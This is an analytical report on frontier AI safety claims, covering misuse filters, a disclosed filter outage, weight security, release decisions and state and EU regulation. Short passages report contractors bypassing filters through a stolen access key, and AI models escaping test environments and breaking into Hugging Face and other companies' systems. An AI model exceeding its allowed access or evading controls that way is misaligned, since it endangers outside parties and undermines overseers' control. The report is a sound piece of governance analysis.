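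Suppose 1% of traffic bypasses both filters, and dangerous requests are as common there as elsewhere. At least 1% of dangerous requests will then get through, however good the filters are.

| Setup | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if all filters miss the same requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters, all traffic covered | 0.25% | 5% |
| Three filters, all traffic covered | 0.0125% | 5% |
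| Two filters, 1% of traffic bypasses them | 1.25% | 5.95% |
| Three filters, 1% of traffic bypasses them | 1.01% | 5.95% |

A third filter cuts the leak by a factor of 20 if the filters cover all traffic and fail independently, but it barely changes the total if 1% of traffic bypasses them. In that case, the company would do better to find the bypass. The real leak could also be larger than the table shows, because attackers who learn of an unfiltered route will prefer it.

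A company can test its safeguard layers together instead of guessing whether they fail independently. Anthropic did this when it counted a test prompt as stopped if the filters caught either the question or the answer. But no test of the filters can measure traffic that never reaches them, so the company also needs a complete list of routes to the model.

Anthropic deliberately leaves some access to its models unfiltered. In February 2026 it allowed up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological filters at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, for users whose legitimate work the filters would block. It also offered unfiltered models on US government networks for classified information. For ordinary access, Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts through its own platform, Amazon's and Google's to check whether the filters blocked the same content on each, but it had left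 another access route out of these tests.

### Eleven months without filters

AI companies pay people to talk with their models and rate the answers, and use this feedback in training. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, and April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

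Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors." CB-1 threat actors have only basic technical training, and the filters were supposed to stop them. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of requests that the filters would have caught. Anthropic's reviewers therefore never saw a record of suspicious traffic, and the company had to go back to the raw transcripts.

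For that review, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the users' messages for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained content that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

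Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Most conversations were short, and the company still believed that a would-be attacker would need repeated help over weeks.

That conclusion is plausible, since few people want to build such weapons and the review found no sign of anyone who did. But it depends on Sonnet 5 having noticed any serious case among 133 million exchanges. The search found hundreds of red-teaming transcripts, which shows that it could detect harmful content but not how many harmful transcripts it missed. The argument from short conversations also relies on the assumption behind the original safeguards, that brief help is not enough. If that assumption is wrong, both the filters and the reassurance about their absence are weaker than Anthropic believed.

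The gap did more to weaken the published claim. In a footnote to its 2025 argument, Anthropic had said it would consider an output filter outage that let harmful answers through worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available, but that it expected such events to be rare. It repeated the footnote in its February 2026 risk report, while the filters were off for the vendors. In August it raised that report's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, explaining that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

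In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview with no filters blocking biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that the eleven-month gap suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." Anthropic had reason to think so, because it had also recently found that models had internet access during cybersecurity tests without anyone noticing. It deserves credit for disclosing the gap, which no outsider could have discovered by testing the public product.

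### Who could steal the model

Filters protect only the copies of a model that the company controls. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the filters and could also use further training to remove any safeguard built into the model. Anthropic noted that such training might even restore dangerous knowledge it had tried to remove by excluding some material from the training data.

A company that claims its model weights are secure should specify which attackers it expects to keep from stealing them. Anthropic's claim covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those state attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten of the company's controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic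 redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six.

Other companies' claims were vaguer in 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares them using a scale of security levels. SL5 is meant to withstand states, and SL3 would be appropriate for the models of that time, according to the post. Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which the post describes as credible but too low. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but didn't name the attackers it could stop. xAI claimed protection against motivated attackers not backed by a state, without giving evidence. The post also questions Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, because an outside hacker can often take over an insider's account. A state that steals a model might also leak or sell it, so excluding states leaves some risk from terrorists too.

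### How much protection is enough

Whether safeguards are adequate also depends on the standard the company sets for them. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic said it couldn't quantify this because nobody has reliable statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them, but admitted that stricter readings were possible. It estimated that the safeguards would still be sufficient if a powerful, publicly known universal jailbreak were available on no more than 10–20% of days.

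This reading is defensible when the alternative is a made-up number. But Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and then judged that it had passed. An outsider who thought one day in ten was far too often could not cite anything in the policy to support that objection.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that no company proved its safeguards would meet its own thresholds. On that criterion, the highest score for safeguards against misuse was 25%, shared by six companies. Amazon, which uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures, had the highest score for security, at 50%. No company set a measurable target such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none scored above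 10% for quantitative safeguard thresholds.

The grades cover written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score suggests. They also involve judgment, and the standard is demanding for a young field. Still, a company should use its framework to say in advance what would count as enough. Stelling and colleagues also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reserved the right to weaken their requirements if a competitor developed dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Safeguards could then be judged adequate by comparison with a careless rival's, even as the total risk to the public grew. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any process for outsiders to verify their safeguards against misuse, and both made it optional.

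## How safety claims enter release decisions

A company that considers its safeguards adequate still has to decide whether to release the model, and people disagree about how much the safety claim affects that decision. Some think the claim constrains the company, which will delay the model, restrict it or add safeguards if the evidence is unfavorable. Others think the company has already decided to release for commercial reasons and writes the claim to justify that choice.

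If safety claims constrain release decisions, we would expect companies to sometimes give up money or time because of a test result. If the claims only justify decisions, we would expect companies to often publish safety documents late, and to loosen their rules when a model is about to break them. Both patterns appear in the record from 2025 and 2026.

### Who decides

Anthropic describes its procedure in the July 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI describes its own in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which in May it still called the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

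| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff experts assess the risks and write the risk report | Staff compile a report on capabilities and, for dangerous models, another on safeguards |
| Review | Other employees comment, and usually trusted outsiders do too | A Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names |
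| Objection | Staff can report breaches anonymously; trustees can request an outside review | Staff can raise concerns; a board committee can reverse a decision |
| Publication | A system card with each release, a risk report every three to six months | Findings with each major deployment |

Executives at both companies make the final decision, and they also have to think about revenue and competitors. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally receive a risk report only after the executives have approved it. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic bases its case largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review. thezvi noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and thought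 it should next time.

OpenAI's advisory group can recommend a release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. But the company's leaders appoint the group's members to one-year terms, and they can reject its advice or decide without it. The board committee can reverse the leaders' decisions, which makes it a stronger check, at least formally.

Release decisions also depend on the people who supply the safety evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same reorganization, and neither shows whether the assessments got better or worse.

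Google DeepMind relies on a "safety case," a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, an internal governance body reviews this argument before the company launches a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. That version also extended the review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research ability. Because the framework assigns the decision to a body rather than a named officer, outsiders know less about who is accountable than they do at the other two companies.

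The public usually sees the safety documents on release day. Outsiders can then criticize the decision, but they are too late to influence it.

### Cases where the evidence changed the release

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 allowed a model's release if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds to need only ordinary safeguards, or if the company had put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place. Under this policy, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, based on their test results.

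However, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that its weapons scenario required many people to have unfiltered access, which was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a theft, and that few employees could steal a model. That argument may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, so the Opus 4 case gives some support to both views.

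The policy also left room to release a model before its safeguards were complete. If Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels." In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, an early critic had complained that the policy did not strictly require a pause and predicted that Anthropic would not pause in practice.

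Anthropic gave up more by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, because it was the company's most capable model. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date." The concern was what people could do with it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it was the first model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically.

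Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Five days before publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had added a statement that it might pause development or deployment even when its commitments about competitors did not require it. The decision to withhold the model is good evidence that Anthropic will hold back a model it considers too dangerous. It is weaker evidence that published rules control releases, because executives could have released the model without breaking one.

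By June 2026 Anthropic had found a way to offer the public a stronger model, Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters. To support the release, Anthropic wrote in the system card that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)." The safety argument thus shaped which model customers could use. Most got Fable 5, and access to Mythos 5 remained limited.

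Another claim in the same card seems to have had less influence. The summary originally described the model's alignment risk as "low," and on June 25 Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from its models to "low," and less than three weeks later it released models with stronger cyber abilities. Anthropic's policy doesn't require any particular action when a rating moves from "very low" to "low," so such a rating informs readers without constraining the company much.

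### The Astra delay

OpenAI's handling of Astra is easier to follow because the company published updates before the release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model.

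These measures delayed work and required additional computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold on August 18 because they did not yet meet the new security rules. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on September 1 and released the model two days later.

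The delay is hard to explain if OpenAI's safety claim was a formality, but the threshold was not its only cause. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That embarrassing and possibly dangerous failure might have slowed OpenAI even without a written framework.

OpenAI also lacked a finished standard for a Critical model. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. For cybersecurity, the framework called for halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On August 18 OpenAI still described the update as future work, and it continued smaller-scale training and testing while holding back its largest run. In the September 1 post, OpenAI explained what a model like Astra needed protection against and announced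 that the protection was sufficient. The threshold caused a delay, but OpenAI set the conditions for ending it as it went along.

### Late and unfinished documents

In its 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release." Companies have not always published such findings on time. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card, and people had been using Grok 4 for weeks before xAI told them that the model's safety depended on safeguards.

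Google's delay in publishing the document for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that it did not treat publication as a condition for release. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped its tests, since staff may have had a full internal assessment before the launch. Late publication matters most for claims about safeguards, because outside researchers who don't know what the safeguards are supposed to do can't point out a gap before users are exposed to it.

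A company can also limit its promise by deciding which models the promise covers. OpenAI's promise covers "frontier" releases, and its framework covers "major deployments." If it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the advisory group decides.

In 2026 some documents were published on time but changed later. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected findings from an outside research group. On September 22, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the Astra card. A dated changelog shows readers what changed, but the executives had made their release decisions before these versions existed, so a reader who wants to know what a company claimed at the time needs the original card.

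### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the other developer's.

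Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide standard by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier.

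For its most capable future models, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a close competitor cannot make that argument. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to its executives when a competitor is close and commercial pressure would be greatest.

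The argument that a company should not stop on its own is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and outsiders can rarely check what the company believes about its rivals. OpenAI's promise to announce any reduction helps, as does Anthropic's promise to acknowledge a high absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. OpenAI's September 1 case for releasing Astra relied on the company's own safeguards and did not use its clause about rivals.

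### Changes that companies don't disclose

A company's rules can constrain it only if people can tell when the rules change. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how well companies disclose such changes. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with the changelogs and announcements that explained each revision. Zhu then compared successive versions one commitment at a time, across twelve revisions by seven developers, which produced 710 entries.

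Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result. Under the strict measure, a material change counted as undisclosed unless someone reading only the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Under the lenient measure, it counted as undisclosed only if the company hadn't mentioned the general type of commitment at all.

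| Revision | Material changes | Undisclosed, strict | Undisclosed, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| All eight revisions with an explanation | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The total also includes one revision each by Meta, Microsoft and Naver. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so Zhu left them out of the disclosure rates.

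Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict measure, companies did not disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for speeding up AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates." In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI promised in its first framework to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version replaced this with an option to use outside evaluators, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

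The exact percentages are less certain than they appear in the table. An AI system based on Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Codes from two other Claude models agreed only moderately with the final codes on whether a company had disclosed a change, though using those models' codes moved the overall rates by just a few points. The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and fell to 49% when Zhu grouped changes by section instead of by commitment.

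The study doesn't show that companies hid changes on purpose. People who write changelogs tend to describe the main themes of a revision, which would leave out many details. That explains why so much goes unmentioned, but not why changes that weaken the rules are left out more often. Zhu suggests that the writers may be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Whatever the reason, someone who relies on the company's explanation will tend to think the rules are stricter than they are.

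For most of its recent revisions, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Of that revision's 86 material changes, 58 were undisclosed under the strict measure. One of the undisclosed changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### Fixed rules and mistaken ones

thezvi thinks companies should honor a threshold even after they have come to believe that it is wrong. People rushing toward a release will find reasons why a rule shouldn't count this time, and a commitment is useful because it rules those reasons out in advance. Ordinary risk management follows similar logic. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then analyzes the risk and compares the result with those criteria.

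The reply is that the first safety frameworks were partly guesswork. Anthropic originally repeated its comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed this to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving the tests. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, saying that the science could not yet justify a precise number. Zhu's method might count such changes as weakenings, but keeping a bad rule can waste testers' time without improving safety.

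thezvi accepts part of this reply. If a company could never relax a rule, he writes, it would never dare to write a strict one. His complaint is that companies change their rules too easily, especially when a particular model is waiting for release. The date of a change is therefore an important clue to its purpose.

By that standard, Anthropic's change to its security rule just before Opus 4 looks bad. So does its May 26, 2026 revision of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The next month, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the new threshold, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. That judgment would have been harder to make under the May 2025 threshold, which concerned substantial help to state programs.

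Anthropic said the new wording better reflected the danger it was worried about. thezvi thinks it reasonable to focus mainly on that danger but doesn't want the company to ignore others. The revision may have made little difference to the release, since Anthropic put biological filters on the public version anyway, but it made the published verdict less reassuring. Anthropic could have avoided this by also reporting whether Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold.

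### Models that are never released

A company's most capable model may be one that the public can't use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release.

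How much Model 2 improves on Mythos 5 depends on the measure. thezvi reported that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's broader capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equated with about a month of progress. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one to Mythos Preview.

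A system card accompanies a release, so a model that is never released may not get one. Anthropic's risk reports fill part of this gap. They must cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes that determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, however long staff have already been using the model. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, so staff had probably been using Model 2 for at least a month before the public learned of it.

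The rule also doesn't count biological and chemical weapons as a reason to report on an internal model. Anthropic may assume that its own staff won't build weapons, but more people can get access to a model than intended. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without biological filters in April 2026 got access while Anthropic was withholding the model from general release.

A model used only inside the company that developed it still carries risks. Anthropic warns in its policy that models used heavily inside AI companies could influence how those companies train later models and tamper with the evidence about whether those later models are safe. A safety claim based only on tests of the public model would not cover these risks.

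Internal models have already done damage outside the companies that built them. Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, and SiliconANGLE reported that one of the models was unreleased. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the models ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on public versions. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that published evaluations may not have represented how companies use their models.

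Switching off a model's safeguards can make a test more accurate, but a published claim that those safeguards are adequate then doesn't apply to the test itself. The company needs a separate argument that the test is safe, based on how well it isolates and monitors the model.

OpenAI has started to make that argument separately. Its framework already covered significant AI agents used only inside the company, but its promise to publish findings applied to major deployments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, described different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further two months earlier, after another model escape led the company to pause training again. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run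 of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice, and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star."

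## How laws and regulators rely on company claims

Laws on frontier models mostly leave the release decision to the developer. The developer writes its own rules for catastrophic risk and gathers its own evidence. The law requires it to publish and follow those rules, and to tell the truth about both the rules and the evidence. A developer can be fined for falsely claiming that its model is safe enough, but no official has to agree with the claim before the release.

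Supporters call this design "trust but verify." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, explains the reasoning. Policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are supposed to check what the companies say, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later.

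The approach suits a field that changes quickly. Anthropic went through nine versions of its own policy in under three years. But it also lets a company decide how much the law requires of it. A developer that promises strict tests breaks the law if it skips one, and it can reduce that risk by promising less.

### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

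The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law therefore doesn't cover a company's claims about whether its chatbot is safe for teenagers.

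| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at the same time as deployment | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
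| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

The transparency report contains basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card can serve as the report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which would be hard to do again under this rule if the model was large enough for the law to cover it.

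The state receives the other two kinds of document in confidence, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Developers may also redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

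California doesn't count a company's use of a model in its own work as deployment, so it doesn't require a public report on a model like Anthropic's Model 2. The state may know more about such a model than the public does, but it gets only a summary the company wrote.

### False statements and good faith

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they are following their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

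A company that sincerely believed a claim without good reason would not meet the second condition. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross" the CB-2 threshold would be hard to challenge under this test, because the company published the evidence on both sides and admitted its uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic also repeated its statement that failures of its biological filters should be rare, without knowing that the filters had been off for its outside contractors for months. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was being dishonest, but whether the statement was reasonable would depend on how carefully a company should check before repeating it.

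SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, not a large developer's separate duty to comply with its framework. A company that misreads its own framework could therefore have a defense for saying it complied but still face a penalty for not complying.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also gives some protection to employees who work on these risks and report violations. That protection may matter more than the fine, since outsiders would struggle to discover most violations without inside help.

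Legislators had considered stronger checks on the companies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, made assessments of internal models confidential and added the good-faith exception. The committee described the result as "a very light-touch approach" that requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no standards for their answers.

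Under SB 53, California relies more on trusting companies' safety claims than on verifying them. The state can compare a company's documents with one another, read incident reports and listen to whistleblowers, but the law does not let it test a model or order an outside audit. California later passed separate laws setting up a system of state-recognized independent auditors for AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

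The law also only partly addresses quiet revisions. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to list every change. It could justify the main theme of a revision and leave readers to find the rest, as Zhu found companies often do.

### New York and Illinois

New York came close to adopting a different kind of law. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act awaiting the governor's decision in October 2025 would have banned deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to a comparison published that month by the Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

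Under that rule, a court might have had to decide whether a model was actually safe enough, and a company could have lost even if it had followed its framework and described everything honestly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days, and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

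Illinois has also passed a law based on California's approach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes both the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than SB 53 and reports that OpenAI backed them. A company that operates nationally has to meet the strictest state requirement on each point, so a stricter reporting rule in one state can affect what the company does in others.

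### What the European Union can demand

The EU gives its regulator much more power to check a claim. Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its hardware secure.

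Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with it. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to write a framework with measurable levels of risk and to decide in advance which are acceptable. They send this framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

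They also send the office a report on each model, normally before putting it on the European market. In it, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and document the tests and safeguards behind that judgment. The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. The public may see only a summary. In California, by contrast, the most detailed account of a released model is usually the one the company chooses to publish.

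The company still writes the report, but the AI Office can check it. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk, and can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

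The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the AI Office promised to work with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment rather than treat them as having broken the code. The strongest legal check on safety claims has therefore been available only since the summer of 2026, and its value will depend on whether the office has enough skilled staff to use it.

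The code is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required.

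The dispute is over safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity ability. OpenAI read it as requiring them only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and so didn't need the safeguards.

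OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, a court would only have to decide whether the safeguards were in place, regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes its compliance depend on a safety claim about that autonomy. OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model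 had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that its tests found no long-range autonomy, but it doesn't show that the model lacked it. A cautious safety framework would treat uncertainty about whether the model had this ability as a reason to add safeguards. In a civil case, however, the attorney general normally has to prove the violation, so the same uncertainty helps the company. This problem will arise wherever a law relies on thresholds that nobody can measure well.

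SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. OpenAI's clarification may have only explained what the rule had always meant, in which case the framework didn't change. But if the clarification narrowed the rule, OpenAI revised its framework in a report about one model, just when the revision would permit that model's release. A judge would probably look for earlier documents showing how OpenAI's staff had understood the rule.

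The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court or regulator has publicly decided whether OpenAI broke the law with this release. In an autumn announcement about a different OpenAI investigation, the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

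Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 asks a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That may not be much to ask, but the case also shows that a company can make even a low standard hard to enforce by writing an unclear plan.

### An attack outside the reporting rules

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how narrow SB 53's reporting rules are. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the break-in didn't trigger the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

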